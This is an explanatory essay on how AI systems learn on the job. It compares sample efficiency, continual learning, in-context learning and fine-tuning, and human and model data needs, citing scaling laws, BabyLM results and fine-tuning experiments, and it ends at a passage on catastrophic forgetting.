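# Learning a new task versus doing a job: sample efficiency and on-the-job learning in AI systems

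## Doing a task, learning a task and remembering what was learned

An AI system may be good at a job because its developers trained it beforehand on a great deal of that job's work, or because it learns the work quickly once it starts. A system can be much stronger in one of these abilities than in the other, and a single test score does not show which one produced it.

Suppose a firm hires two workers for the same role. The first starts at 80% of full competence and stays there. The second starts at 40% and gains ten percentage points a week until levelling off at 100% after six weeks. The first worker leads 80 to 40 on a test on day one. The second draws level after four weeks and leads 90 to 80 on a test at the start of week six. Both tests are accurate, but which worker is the better hire depends on how long the job lasts. The second worker's total output doesn't catch up until the end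 of week nine, so the firm should prefer the first worker for an eight-week contract.

### The learning curve

A worker's performance can be plotted as a line, P(n), where n is the number of units of experience in the role. The starting height, P(0), is prior skill, and the slope is how fast the worker learns on the job. Job performance is the height of the line at the time of measurement, regardless of how the worker acquired the skill.

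An ordinary benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with scores, measures one point on this line, usually close to P(0). This is true of most tests of AI agents, which are systems that use tools and take actions as well as answering questions. As Zhao, Tu, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Continual Learning Exam*, such benchmarks present tasks separately and score them independently, so the results show how well an agent solves tasks but not whether a month of practice would help. An agent has some room to learn during a long task, but it starts the next task without that experience.

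*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tracks more of an agent's progress as it learns. In one test, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of Amazon product reviews. The names in the database are deliberately obscure (the column for verified status is "vrf"), and prices are in whole cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its score is the share of that budget it leaves unused. General skill with databases determines how well the agent does at first, but it can learn which prices are in cents only by working with this particular database. Halfway through, tables are renamed and column formats change, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

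A rising score alone would not prove that a system is learning, because the later questions might be easier. Asawa and colleagues therefore run each system a second time, starting afresh on every question, and compare the two runs. They do this because, as with the two workers, a generally strong system can score highly without learning, while a weaker one can score lower but improve.

Psychologists who study human workers disagree about whether quick learners keep their lead as everyone gains experience. *The Influence of Individual and Team Cognitive Ability*, a field study in nuclear power plants, describes two views. On the convergent view, the knowledge a job requires is finite, so quick learners lead at first but everyone ends up at the same level. On the divergent view, even undemanding jobs hold more to learn than people expect, and quick learners keep their lead. A later review,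 *Commenting on the “Great Debate”*, reports that general ability matters most early on, when the work involves a lot of new information. Other abilities matter more as people learn the task, except where the work is too complex or inconsistent to become routine.

The same disagreement matters for machines. If a job's knowledge is finite and a developer can collect it in advance, an employer may only need a system that performs well from the start. How quickly the system learns on the job matters more when much of that knowledge exists only inside one firm or keeps changing.

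### Where a language model can learn

A language model is a neural network, built from layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, gives a standard account of how developers set the weights. In pre-training, the model works through billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more specific dataset, such as a large collection of radiological images. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes many attempts at a task, and the weights are adjusted to favour whatever scored well. These attempts often take place in an RL environment, a simulated workplace or task with automatic scoring.

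What a model learns in training is available in every later session and in every copy of the model. Ordinary use does not add to it. Transformer's early 2026 explainer *Teaching AI to learn* notes that telling a chatbot it did a good job has no effect on its weights. Developers keep the weights fixed partly because of cost, but a worse problem is that training on new material can wipe out earlier abilities. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and Zhao and colleagues trace it to 1989 research on neural networks. The usual remedy is rehearsal, which mixes old examples in with the new. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) cites evidence from language models that earlier abilities can survive a sequence of fine-tuning runs with rehearsal, and that catastrophic forgetting follows without it.

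A model can also learn within a session from its input, which holds the instructions, any documents and the conversation so far. It can use examples or corrections in the input to do better without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts an interview programme on AI, gave an example in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). He would co-write a piece with a model, paragraph by paragraph. The model's suggestions for the first four paragraphs were bad, so he rewrote them and showed it his versions. It then began to make good suggestions, but it lost what it had learned when the session ended.

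Longer sessions help only up to a point. A model's input has a maximum length, and *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) notes that performance can drop sharply even within that limit, depending on the input's length and where the relevant evidence appears in it. The model also carries internal working states from one step to the next, but *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) classes these as not durable, since they keep a session coherent but are lost when it ends unless something exports them.

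Patel compared how much a model stores per token (a word or a piece of one) in training and during a session, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026). Meta's Llama 3 70B has 70 billion 16-bit weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which comes to about 0.075 bits of weights per token. During a session, the same model stores about 320 kilobytes for every token it reads, roughly 35 million times as much. The session's record is therefore very detailed, but it takes up so much space that it would be hard to keep extending it for the length of a career.

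A system can learn across sessions in two ways. The simpler one is to save notes. The harness (called "scaffolding" in the safety report) is the software that supplies the model's tools, memory and instructions. It can write down what happened in one session and put the relevant part into the model's input in the next. Notes can last indefinitely, and people can read, correct or delete them, which is very hard to do with a fact spread across billions of weights.

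Notes can fail too. An old note may rank too low in a search to reach the model, which *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* calls "functional forgetting". *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes a slower failure, in which stale and low-quality entries pile up in an unpruned store until searches return mostly noise. A memory system therefore has to discard some entries.

The other way is to change the weights using experience from real use. Cursor, a company that sells AI coding tools, does this with its model Composer. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company collects users' responses to the current version, turns them into rewards, adjusts the weights, tests for regressions and releases the result. A new version can ship as often as every five hours. What the model learns persists in the weights and reaches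 every user of the new version, but it learns from the pooled behaviour of many people. Patel observed in June 2026 that no model had yet been seen to learn different things for different users this way, because one person's session supplies too little data. Jackson and colleagues say they are exploring versions for particular organisations.

### Do saved notes count as learning?

Researchers disagree about this, partly over what the words mean. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) takes the strict view that an agent that writes insights into a file is still the same frozen model in every session, and that its new ability depends on having the file available. Transformer compares such a model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on himself. In his 2025 essay, Patel compared the situation to a saxophone lesson in which each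 student gets one attempt. At the first mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes down what went wrong, and the next student has to play from those notes alone. Patel thought no set of instructions would ever get a student to play well.

The opposite view is that the weights are one of several places to keep experience. Zhao and colleagues write the learner as a pair (θ, s), where θ is the weights and s is whatever the harness has saved. They define learning as any experience-driven update to θ, s or both. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* likewise argues that an agent can learn continually with its base model unchanged, but only if the saved memory improves what the agent does next, beyond letting it recall stored facts.

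That condition seems the right one for measuring work. If the fifth assignment goes better because of the first four, the curve has a slope, wherever the experience was stored. The strict view still helps predict which slopes to expect. A note should be enough to record that prices are in cents. Notes may not capture a feel for what makes a video clip engaging, and changing the weights might be the only way to retain that kind of skill.

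Patel doubted in 2025 that RL fine-tuning could fill this gap, because it looked nothing like the way his own editors had improved. Ryan Greenblatt disagreed in a comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast essay. He guessed that people on the job mostly notice that something went well or badly and update on it, which is close to what RL does. He thought models lag at judging their own work reliably and at getting much out of each update. Both are differences of degree, and he thought both were shrinking.

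### Learning fast and keeping what was learned

Sample efficiency means getting a lot out of each update, so that a learner needs little data or experience to reach a given level of skill. The learning curve shows how much experience each level took. The second worker, for example, needs four weeks to reach 80%. The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence in a similar way, as efficiency at acquiring skills. Continual learning is the separate ability to improve over a series of tasks by keeping and reusing experience, without losing earlier skills.

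Learning quickly and remembering what was learned are separate abilities. If the second worker forgot everything each weekend, they would still learn as fast as before, rising from 40% to 50% every week, but they would never overtake anyone. A third worker who also started at 40%, gained half a point a week and forgot nothing would reach 80% after 80 weeks.

Within a session, a language model can learn from a handful of corrections, but it loses what it learned when the session ends. In training, it needs vast numbers of examples, but it retains what it learned for as long as its weights stay fixed.

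Factories face a version of the problem in which data is plentiful and the main difficulty is forgetting. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) examines models that predict maintenance needs at Bosch, where 25 product configurations came into production over five years. A model had to learn each new configuration without getting worse at the older ones still being made, and there was too much sensor data to store it all and retrain from scratch. Continual learning methods lowered cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with alternatives such as plain fine-tuning or a separate model for each configuration.

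An office job is harder because it requires both abilities at once. One role in one firm produces rather little data, and the learner has to retain what it teaches. Patel's 2026 essay makes this argument and also gives the best case against it. People often say that new employees are not worth their cost for the first six months. If a model could hold six months of work in a single session, it could use its fast in-context learning throughout and would not need to update its weights. Patel doubts that the memory requirements allow this. This is an engineering problem, and solving it would make the missing weight updates matter much less.

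### What counts as a sample

Sample efficiency has no fixed unit. A "sample" may be a word of text, a practice attempt, an action or a work assignment, and how efficient a learner looks can depend on which of these is counted.

In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, also from June 2026, Patel notes that a student might work through a textbook problem once or twice, while a common form of RL has the model make hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task. A comparison that counts problems rather than attempts misses this difference. The choice of measure also matters for EfficientZero, a game-playing system. Given two hours with an Atari game new to both, it would probably beat a human novice, so it is the more efficient learner by hours of real play. But by Patel's account it also plays dozens of simulated games for every step it takes in the real one, and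 if those count as experience, its advantage may well disappear.

Office tasks raise the same difficulty. In the database test, one agent might master the layout during the first question by spending all 15 queries on it, while another spends three queries on each of ten questions and finishes at the same level. The first agent needed fewer assignments (one against ten) and fewer queries (15 against 30). If the second agent had spent only one query per question, it would have used fewer queries than the first but still needed more assignments. Counts in hours and tokens are also far apart for Composer, a commercial product. Jackson and colleagues can turn users' reactions into a new version in about five hours, but each cycle consumes billions of tokens.

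## How much data people and models need: estimates and scaling theory

By adulthood, a person raised in a talkative home has encountered a few hundred million words. Leading language models train on tens of trillions of tokens, perhaps hundreds of trillions. The belief that AI systems learn inefficiently rests largely on this comparison, which is hard to interpret.

### Counting words

In the June 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast essay on data, Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. Eighteen years at roughly 15 waking hours a day is about 100,000 hours, or 200 million words. He compares this with tens to hundreds of trillions of training tokens and calls the gap "close to a million fold".

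That is the top of his range. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times the human figure, and it takes 200 trillion to reach a million times. Developers of the leading closed models rarely publish their token counts, but some makers of open models do. Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens are 75,000 times Patel's figure for a person, and the 36 trillion behind Alibaba's Qwen 3 are 180,000 times. (Patel treats a word as one token. It is usually slightly more, which trims these ratios by perhaps a quarter.)

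The psychologist Michael Frank made a similar estimate in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023). He put a soft upper bound of about a million words a month on the speech around a child. Patel's rate is close to that bound, at a little over 900,000. Frank then added two or three books a week from later childhood, which brings a keen reader to about 400 million words by age 20. Children who grow up with little speech around them may hear only 100,000 words a month, or about 30 million by the same age. They can also learn the rules of a new board game at school.

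Frank found that models trained on 0.5 to 3.6 trillion tokens had used 1,000 to 100,000 times as much data as people. The gap is wider now because training sets have grown. His bounds for people and Patel's range for models combine as follows.

| Words met by about age 20 | Ratio to 10 trillion tokens | Ratio to 200 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 400 million (much speech, much reading) | 25,000 | 500,000 |
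| 200 million (Patel's figure) | 50,000 | 1 million |
| 30 million (little speech, no reading) | about 330,000 | about 7 million |

These counts of what each learner took in would measure sample efficiency only if both learners reached the same level, which they don't. A frontier model can write in dozens of languages and answer questions on law, medicine and organic chemistry, and no 20-year-old can do all that. Nobody knows how few tokens a model would need to learn only what one 20-year-old knows.

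Frank also worries that researchers usually test models on complex reasoning problems but give children simple tasks with a lot of help. He still expects a gap under matched tests, because human adults pass most of the tests that models take and have encountered far fewer words. That seems right, but it is much better evidence for a large gap than for any particular estimate of its size.

### Learning to drive

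Patel's second comparison is with driving, which a teenager can learn in about 20 hours of practice. By around mid-2026, Waymo's cars had driven about 200 million miles without a human driver, and Tesla's customers had driven 10 billion miles using its supervised self-driving software. If the teenager averages 30 miles an hour, 20 hours of practice covers 600 miles. Waymo's total is more than 300,000 times that distance, and Tesla's is about 17 million times.

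But these ratios compare only a person's driving practice with all of a machine's training. A teenager learning to drive already has 16 years' experience of seeing, moving and predicting what other people will do. Patel allows for this and says the gap is still at least three to four orders of magnitude. Sixteen years of waking life is about 90,000 hours. Tesla's miles represent some 330 million hours, about 3,700 times as many, which fits his claim. Waymo's represent fewer than 7 million hours, about 75 times as many, which is well below the gap he claims.

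Neither company's mileage accurately measures its training data. Most of Tesla's miles are uneventful and probably teach the software very little, while Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles, which could raise its ratio to about a thousand. Robotaxis must also drive better than newly licensed teenagers, who crash so often that no city would accept a fleet that drove like them.

A fairer test would give a general-purpose learner 18 years' worth of video, books and virtual worlds, followed by 30 hours of driving practice. Nobody has built a system that could pass. This is better evidence that current methods lack something people have than the mileage is, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the learning method and how much from the size of the network.

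### What larger models could save

Larger models learn more from the same data. The human brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, while Patel estimates that frontier models have about 5 trillion parameters (weights). If a synapse is worth about one parameter, models might simply be too small to learn as people do.

Scaling laws offer a way to check. These are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that predict a model's error from its size and its data. The best known comes from the 2022 "Chinchilla" paper by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, and Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, state it in this form (with slightly different letters):

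L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. The second term shrinks as the model grows and the third as the data grows. A, B, a and b are constants found by fitting the formula to data.

Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed budget has to trade size against data. At the best split, moving a little of the budget from one to the other changes nothing, which requires

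a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

The size term is therefore b/a times the data term, and the loss above E is (1 + b/a) × B/D^b.

Now let the model grow without limit. The size term vanishes, and the data term can rise to fill the space it leaves while the total loss stays the same. If D′ is the smaller amount of data that is now enough, then B/D′^b = (1 + b/a) × B/D^b, and so

D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b)

A, B, E and the budget cancel out, so the saving depends only on the exponents. The Chinchilla paper's fit has a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, which gives a saving of about 8.5 times. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the same data and got roughly 0.35 and 0.37, which gives about 7 times. Patel's figure of about ten is therefore slightly high, but this doesn't affect his argument, because even an infinitely large model would reduce a 50,000-fold gap only to about 6,000-fold. A model with 100 trillion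 parameters, like the brain, would be 20 times the size Patel gives for frontier models, and its saving would be only about four times.

The result depends on where the model starts. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) gives the Chinchilla rule of thumb as 20 tokens per parameter, which would match Patel's 5 trillion parameters with 100 trillion tokens. But developers often train small models on far more, up to 2,000 tokens per parameter, because small models are cheap to run. Such a model is much too small for its data, and by the same algebra, unlimited size would cut its data needs by a factor of about 300 with the original exponents, or 150 with the refitted ones.

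Driverless cars may need more data partly because their onboard computers can only hold small models. Tesla's Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for perhaps 32 billion parameters at four bits each. That is less than a thousandth of the number of synapses in the human brain. This explanation assumes that driving follows a similar scaling law, in which smaller models need more data to reach the same performance.

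The derivation also assumes that the model sees each piece of text once and that the architecture and training method stay the same. It takes a curve fitted to models of at most about 16 billion parameters and extends it to infinity. Patel concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve. That follows if the formula holds, but the formula doesn't show what the other curve is or how hard it would be to reach.

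*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024) speculates that the brain is an enormously oversized network that learns in very large steps from a small, varied dataset, performs badly for years, and then settles into solutions that generalise well. Such a learner would break the assumption of a fixed training method. The essay calls this hypothesis "unlikely", and the test it suggests, a short and aggressive training run on a model with trillions of parameters, would be expensive.

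### Training on scarce text with plenty of computing power

Researchers have tested the one-pass assumption with far fewer resources. Each year, the amount of web text grows by about 3%, while the computing power developers use for pre-training grows about fourfold, so developers have a practical reason to ask how much more they can extract from the same text.

Kim and colleagues fixed the data at 200 million tokens of web text, which happens to be about Patel's figure for a human childhood, and set no limit on computing. Using a bigger model and repeating the text helps up to a point, after which the model starts to memorise its training text and gets worse on new text. Their 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than one with 600 million parameters.

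Two fairly old techniques helped, weight decay and ensembling. Weight decay constantly pulls the weights towards zero, which discourages memorising. The best setting for their largest models was 30 times the usual one, and with it the loss fell steadily as the models grew. Ensembling averages the predictions of several separately trained models. Three 300-million-parameter models together beat the estimated limit for a single model of any size, possibly because each learns different patterns in the text.

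Kim and colleagues estimated how much text the ordinary approach would need to match each result. Extrapolating to infinite size, they found that it would need 2.29 times as much text to match weight decay alone and 5.17 times as much to match the full combination. To match the best ensemble they actually trained, it would need 3.75 times as much. They could also compress most of an ensemble's advantage into a single small model, so the saving doesn't depend on running many models at once.

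Later work achieved larger gains with even less text. In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) trained 1.8-billion-parameter models on 100 million tokens, the set-up of a public contest named Slowrun. They saved a snapshot of the model every two passes through the text, trained each new snapshot partly to imitate the one before, and combined the snapshots' predictions. After 960 passes in total, the combined predictions were as good as a simple public training recipe would produce with about 12.9 times as much data. A plain ensemble already reached about ten times. With the same number of passes, the new method raised this to twelve, and the much longer run raised it to 12.9.

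Baron and colleagues studied how to use increasing amounts of compute when the training data is fixed at 100 million tokens. An earlier scaling law for repeated data adds a fourth term to the formula, a penalty that rises with the number of passes and the size of the model. With that penalty, the law no longer predicts that a larger model is always better. Even so, models trained with its recommended settings made worse predictions beyond a fairly modest amount of compute. When Baron and colleagues adjusted the weight decay and learning rate as the models grew, and used part of the compute for ensembles, the loss kept falling as compute increased.

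So the exponents in the Chinchilla formula depend on how models are trained. With better-tuned training, Kim and colleagues found an exponent for model size of 1.02, against Chinchilla's 0.34. Data efficiency has room to improve, and until recently developers had little reason to improve it, because fresh text was cheaper than extra computing. But the gains so far are small compared with the gap between people and models. If the full 12.9-fold gain carried over to frontier models, which nobody has tested, a 50,000-fold gap would shrink to about 4,000. Including the 8.5-fold gain from unlimited size would still leave a gap of about 450, even though this surely counts some of the same saving twice.

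### Models on a human-sized corpus

The BabyLM challenge turns the comparison round by fixing the data at a human scale and measuring what a model can learn from it. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, set limits of 100 million words for one track and 10 million for another. The rules also limit total reading to ten times the corpus, since a child doesn't hear the same sentence hundreds of times. (Some children do watch the same video hundreds of times, as *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* points out.)

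The scores vary widely between tests. On BLiMP, where a model has to prefer the grammatical sentence of a pair, *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports a best score of 80.75% in the 100-million-word English track as of May 2026. On EWoK, which tests basic world knowledge, the best score in the same track was 59.54% when *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) went to press. Guessing would give 50% on either test.

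The 10-million-word track shows the same pattern. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) recorded the public leaderboard on September 8, 2026, before the organisers had made any awards. Among ten leading entries, grammar scores ranged from 67 to 73%, while scores on everyday physical reasoning ranged from 36 to 41%, where chance is 37.5%. The top entry led by less than half a point, with an overall average of about 42. It came from an automated research system that Yang's team had built. The system did its own literature review, experiments and analysis.

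Progress from year to year has also been modest. In 2025, the organisers entered the previous year's winning design as a baseline. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that no new entry in the 100-million-word track beat it on language tasks (the best new entry scored 58.4, and the best version of the baseline scored 63.0). Some models matched Llama 70B on grammar but fell short of both Llama and people on the broader language-understanding tests.

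In-context learning, which bears directly on learning at work, itself takes a lot of data to develop, at least with ordinary training. The organisers considered replacing the fine-tuning that some of their tests require with prompts that contain no worked examples. They gave up because in-context learning doesn't emerge reliably from the small amount of text their models are trained on. They cite earlier research in which the internal mechanism behind it appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, between 6 and 25 times what a person encounters by age 20.

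The data gap between people and models depends on the skill, so a single ratio of their word counts can't describe it well. Models can learn a good deal of grammar from about as many words as a child encounters, but they need much more text to learn facts about the world.

### Evolution, the senses and replay

A common objection to all these counts is that they leave out most of what a person learns from. Critics usually cite evolution first, arguing that a newborn has hundreds of millions of years of training behind it, while a new network starts from random weights.

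Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold the result. He gives its size as 3 gigabytes, with only 1 to 2% coding for proteins. *AI Learning Efficiency*, from Wellesley College's computer science department, gives a better figure of about 700 megabytes, since the genome has about 3 billion letters and each needs only two bits. The weights of a 5-trillion-parameter model take up about 10 terabytes at 16 bits each, over 13,000 times as much. The Wellesley page adds that any inherited knowledge of language would have to work equally well for every language, because genes don't vary with the language people speak.

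This rules out babies being born with something like a pre-trained model's weights, but they could still inherit something smaller that saves a great deal of data. Frank mentions theories in which infants start with core knowledge of objects, agents and events, or with brain structures that lead them to it quickly. Patel thinks evolution found good settings and goals for the learning process, which might take very little space to write down. If so, the objection explains why people are efficient learners but doesn't make them any less efficient. There would also be some hope that engineers could find equally compact tricks, though evolution had a very long time to search.

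The more serious objection to these estimates is that they leave out sensory experience. Patel estimates that including sights, sounds and touch would raise a childhood's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. At 100 billion, a model trained on 10 trillion tokens would have had only 100 times as much data as the child. Counting raw signals can even put the child ahead. The optic nerve has about a million fibres per eye, each carrying perhaps 10 bits a second. Allowing for the overlap between the two eyes, a 12-year-old has received about 2.4 × 10^15 bits through them. A text corpus of 40 trillion tokens, at about four bits of information each, holds 1.6 × 10^14 bits, about a fifteenth as much.

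*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* dismisses the raw bit rate as meaningless because most of the signal is redundant. Someone who stares at a screen for an hour, for example, receives a huge number of bits but learns almost nothing. Both it and Patel also cite blind and deaf people as evidence. If sensory bandwidth made people intelligent, those who lack most of it would be much less intelligent in general, and they aren't.

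This is good evidence that no single sense is essential, but weaker evidence that sensory experience as a whole contributes little, because a blind child still handles objects, moves around and hears people talk about what is happening. Patel goes further and says that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. But a sign language is a full language, so a deaf child with fluent signing parents may not lack linguistic input.

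Adding images to a model's training hasn't yet shown a large benefit either. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* notes that mixing text with other kinds of data hasn't changed scaling exponents much. In BabyLM's track for text and images, no entry beat the organisers' baseline in 2024, and the only entry in 2025 fell well short of it. Charpentier and colleagues accept that the image features they supplied may have held entrants back, so the results are a poor test of what a child gains from seeing.

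In 2025 the same challenge tested Frank's third explanation, that children learn through conversation suited to them, by letting small models practise with feedback from a larger teacher model. The best of these models scored 37.6 on the combined average, barely above the organisers' interactive baseline (37.3) and below the best baseline trained on plain text (43.5).

Replay also complicates estimates of how much data people learn from. People rehearse conversations, imagine what might have happened and, during sleep, reactivate traces of the day. If each real experience leads to many imagined ones, a person's true training set is larger than word counts suggest. EfficientZero's simulated games make its training data hard to count for the same reason.

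Time limits how much replay can add. People take in little that is new while rehearsing a memory, so waking replay displaces fresh experience. Sleep adds some 50,000 hours over a childhood, but to bring 200 million words up to 10 trillion in that time, the brain would have to replay language at nearly 100,000 times the rate at which it first took the words in. Replay could perhaps work on compressed summaries much faster than real time, but no one has shown anything on that scale. For an engineer with little data and plenty of computing power, replay is still a way to be sample-efficient. Mandal and colleagues used a crude version of it when they made 960 passes over their text.

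### A whole education or one more skill

Some researchers reject comparing the total amounts of data that people and models learn from. They argue that a person starting a new job has already had an education, so the fair comparison is with a model that has already been trained, with both learning something new from the same few examples. A frontier model often learns an unfamiliar notation from one example, or a software interface from one reading of its manual. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* lists other cases in which networks learn about as efficiently as people or animals, including models that learn to translate an unfamiliar language from a single grammar book.

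People depend on earlier learning just as heavily. In 2018, Rachit Dubey and colleagues disguised the ladders, monsters and other familiar objects in a simple platform game. The time people needed to finish it rose from under two minutes to more than 20. Similar disguises made little difference to an RL agent on a smaller version of the game, because it had no earlier learning about such objects to draw on.

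To predict how a system will cope with a new job, the right comparison is between the amounts of data that a person and the system each need to learn it. That ratio can't be worked out from the total number of words each has encountered, nor can the totals be worked out from it. Suppose a person has encountered 200 million words and a model 20 trillion, or 100,000 times as many. Both then master a new subject from the same ten books, about a million words, so the ratio for that subject is one. If the model had needed a thousand times as many books, the ratio for the subject would have been a thousand, but the ratio of the totals would have barely changed.

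Patel thinks models also need far more data than people to learn a new skill after pre-training. He writes that an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language, whereas a model needs something like that. His evidence is the large amount of expert-made training data that developers buy for each skill. But developers may buy much more than the models need. Patel himself says that a developer can waste a lot of data and still benefit when one round of training serves billions of sessions.

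Kim and colleagues took Llama 3.2 3B, an already trained model, and trained it further on mathematical text. With the standard settings, 4 billion tokens raised its average score on three maths tests from 24% to 31%. Smaller batches and repeated passes over the same 4 billion tokens raised it to 36%, and an ensemble of eight such models reached 41%, slightly better than standard training on the full 73 billion tokens. They estimated that the standard method used 17.5 times as much data as necessary.

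Even the smaller version used four billion tokens, which is at least ten times all the language a keen reader has encountered by age 20 and about 4,000 times as much as ten maths books contain. But Kim and colleagues were trying to match a score with less text, and did not look for the smallest amount that would teach the subject. Their model was also small, and larger models generally need less new data to learn the same thing.

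## Controlled experiments on teaching a trained model something new

A firm might give a new AI system a few documents and a few dozen corrections during the system's first week, far less than the four billion tokens of mathematical text that Kim and colleagues used to improve a small model. Other researchers have run controlled experiments with amounts closer to what a system would get in a week at work, some as small as a single sentence. Fine-tuned models usually learn to repeat the new material fairly easily. They are worse at using it in ways the training text didn't show, and they often lose some of their earlier abilities.

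### Eight statements about chess

Han and McClelland (2025), in *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don’t*, gave people and models the same thing to learn, an invented ranking of Einstein, Presley, Lincoln, Roosevelt and Kennedy by chess ability. Without seeing the ranking itself, learners answered true-or-false questions about its four pairs of neighbours, such as whether Lincoln is better at chess than Einstein. The two names in each pair always appeared in the same order. Each pair had a "better" and a "worse" version, which made eight statements, and 72 people went through them 20 times with immediate feedback. The test then covered all ten possible pairs in both orders. Some questions reversed a trained statement, and others required learners to combine several.

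The researchers also fine-tuned three open models, each with about 70 billion parameters, on these statements. In a separate run, they left the weights unchanged and put five rounds of statements and answers in the models' input.

People took ten rounds on average, or about 80 answers, to pass 90% on the trained statements. Fine-tuning took 35 rounds (about 280 answers), and in-context learning took at most two (16 answers). The fine-tuning figure depends on training settings, which the researchers searched only lightly.

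The final test is better evidence of a real difference between the models and people. The fine-tuned models got every trained statement right, compared with 97% for people, but did no better than chance on the reversals. Across the whole test, the models scored 73 to 79% and people scored 86 to 90%. Both groups did better when the ranking put Einstein above Presley, though for people the difference was too small to be reliable. Only eight of the 40 test questions were trained statements, so a learner who memorised those and guessed the rest would score 60%. The models had learned something beyond the statements, but a good deal less than people had.

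Most of the successful people had built the ranking in their heads without being told to. They scored about ten points higher than those who had memorised separate statements, and they answered faster. When Han and McClelland gave Llama 3.1 70B the finished ranking in its input, it answered almost perfectly. But the models hadn't done the hard part, which was building the ranking themselves.

The comparison somewhat overstates how well people do, because it leaves out the 18 who never learned the statements well enough. The models are also old. Current ones reason much better about what is in their input, so they would probably do well on the in-context version, but that wouldn't show that fine-tuning had improved.

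### Storing a fact and being able to use it

A model can learn a sentence perfectly and still fail to reverse it because fine-tuning makes each word in the training text a little more probable given the words before it. Training on "B's mother is A" makes "A" more likely after "B's mother is", but it doesn't directly make "B" more likely after "A's son is". A large body of text usually states the same fact in other ways too. A few examples provide much less variety, and a model can fit them without learning anything that helps with other questions.

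Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, tested whether failures came from the material or the way of learning. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash invented facts either as fine-tuning data or in its input. One dataset described fictional celebrities, always giving the name before the description. The test gave a description and asked the model to choose among four names. The fine-tuned model got almost none right, much worse than guessing, because it tended to choose names that had appeared after a description in training. With the whole dataset in its input, the model got nearly all of them right.

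The gap between fine-tuning and in-context learning was smaller when the facts formed a connected system. Lampinen and colleagues built a hierarchy of 110 categories, replaced the real words with nonsense and spread the facts over 2,200 short documents. Fine-tuning now produced some correct reversals, possibly because the model could also infer the answer from related facts. In-context learning was still moderately better, even though the model had only an eighth of the documents in its input. Neither method did well when the documents gave only one fact about a category.

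To improve fine-tuning, the researchers had a model read the facts in its input and write rephrasings, reversals and consequences of them, which they added to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning then often did better than in-context learning. The added text contained no new facts, but it spelled out what the original facts implied. The people who succeeded in the chess experiment had done something similar when they turned eight statements into one ranking.

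Fine-tuning sometimes works better than in-context learning. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) taught an artificial grammar to 18 models of up to 13 billion parameters by showing them strings that followed its rules. They then tested whether each model assigned higher probability to new correct strings than to almost identical incorrect ones. After about 512 examples, fine-tuning brought every model close to a perfect score, while results from in-context learning varied widely and were usually worse. On altered grammars, the two methods performed equally well, but both did well only when the change was small.

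These results are compatible because fine-tuning is good at teaching a model to produce more outputs like the hundreds of examples it was trained on, while in-context learning is better at applying a few facts in new ways. An insurer with thousands of past claims could reasonably fine-tune a model to sort new ones, but fine-tuning is much less suited to teaching it a pricing rule that a manager mentions once.

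### How new training overwrites old skills

A neural network uses the same weights for many skills, so a change that helps with one can damage another. Let g_new be the gradient of the loss on a new example, meaning the direction in which changing the weights would raise the loss fastest. A simple training step moves the weights a small distance η the opposite way. To a first approximation, the loss on an old example then changes by

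ΔL_old ≈ −η (g_old · g_new)

When the gradients for a new and an old example point in similar directions, their dot product is positive and learning the new example also helps with the old one. A negative product means that the old loss rises. Rehearsal works because continued training on old examples counters weight changes that would raise their loss, a correction that is missing when a developer trains on new material alone. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) measured these products for questions a model could already answer, and found that forgetting was concentrated among the questions with the most strongly negative products.

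Training a model on one subject can severely reduce its performance on another, even when the two seem unrelated. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), ordinary training on medical exam questions cut a Qwen3 model's score on school maths by 32.5 points, to 44.1%.

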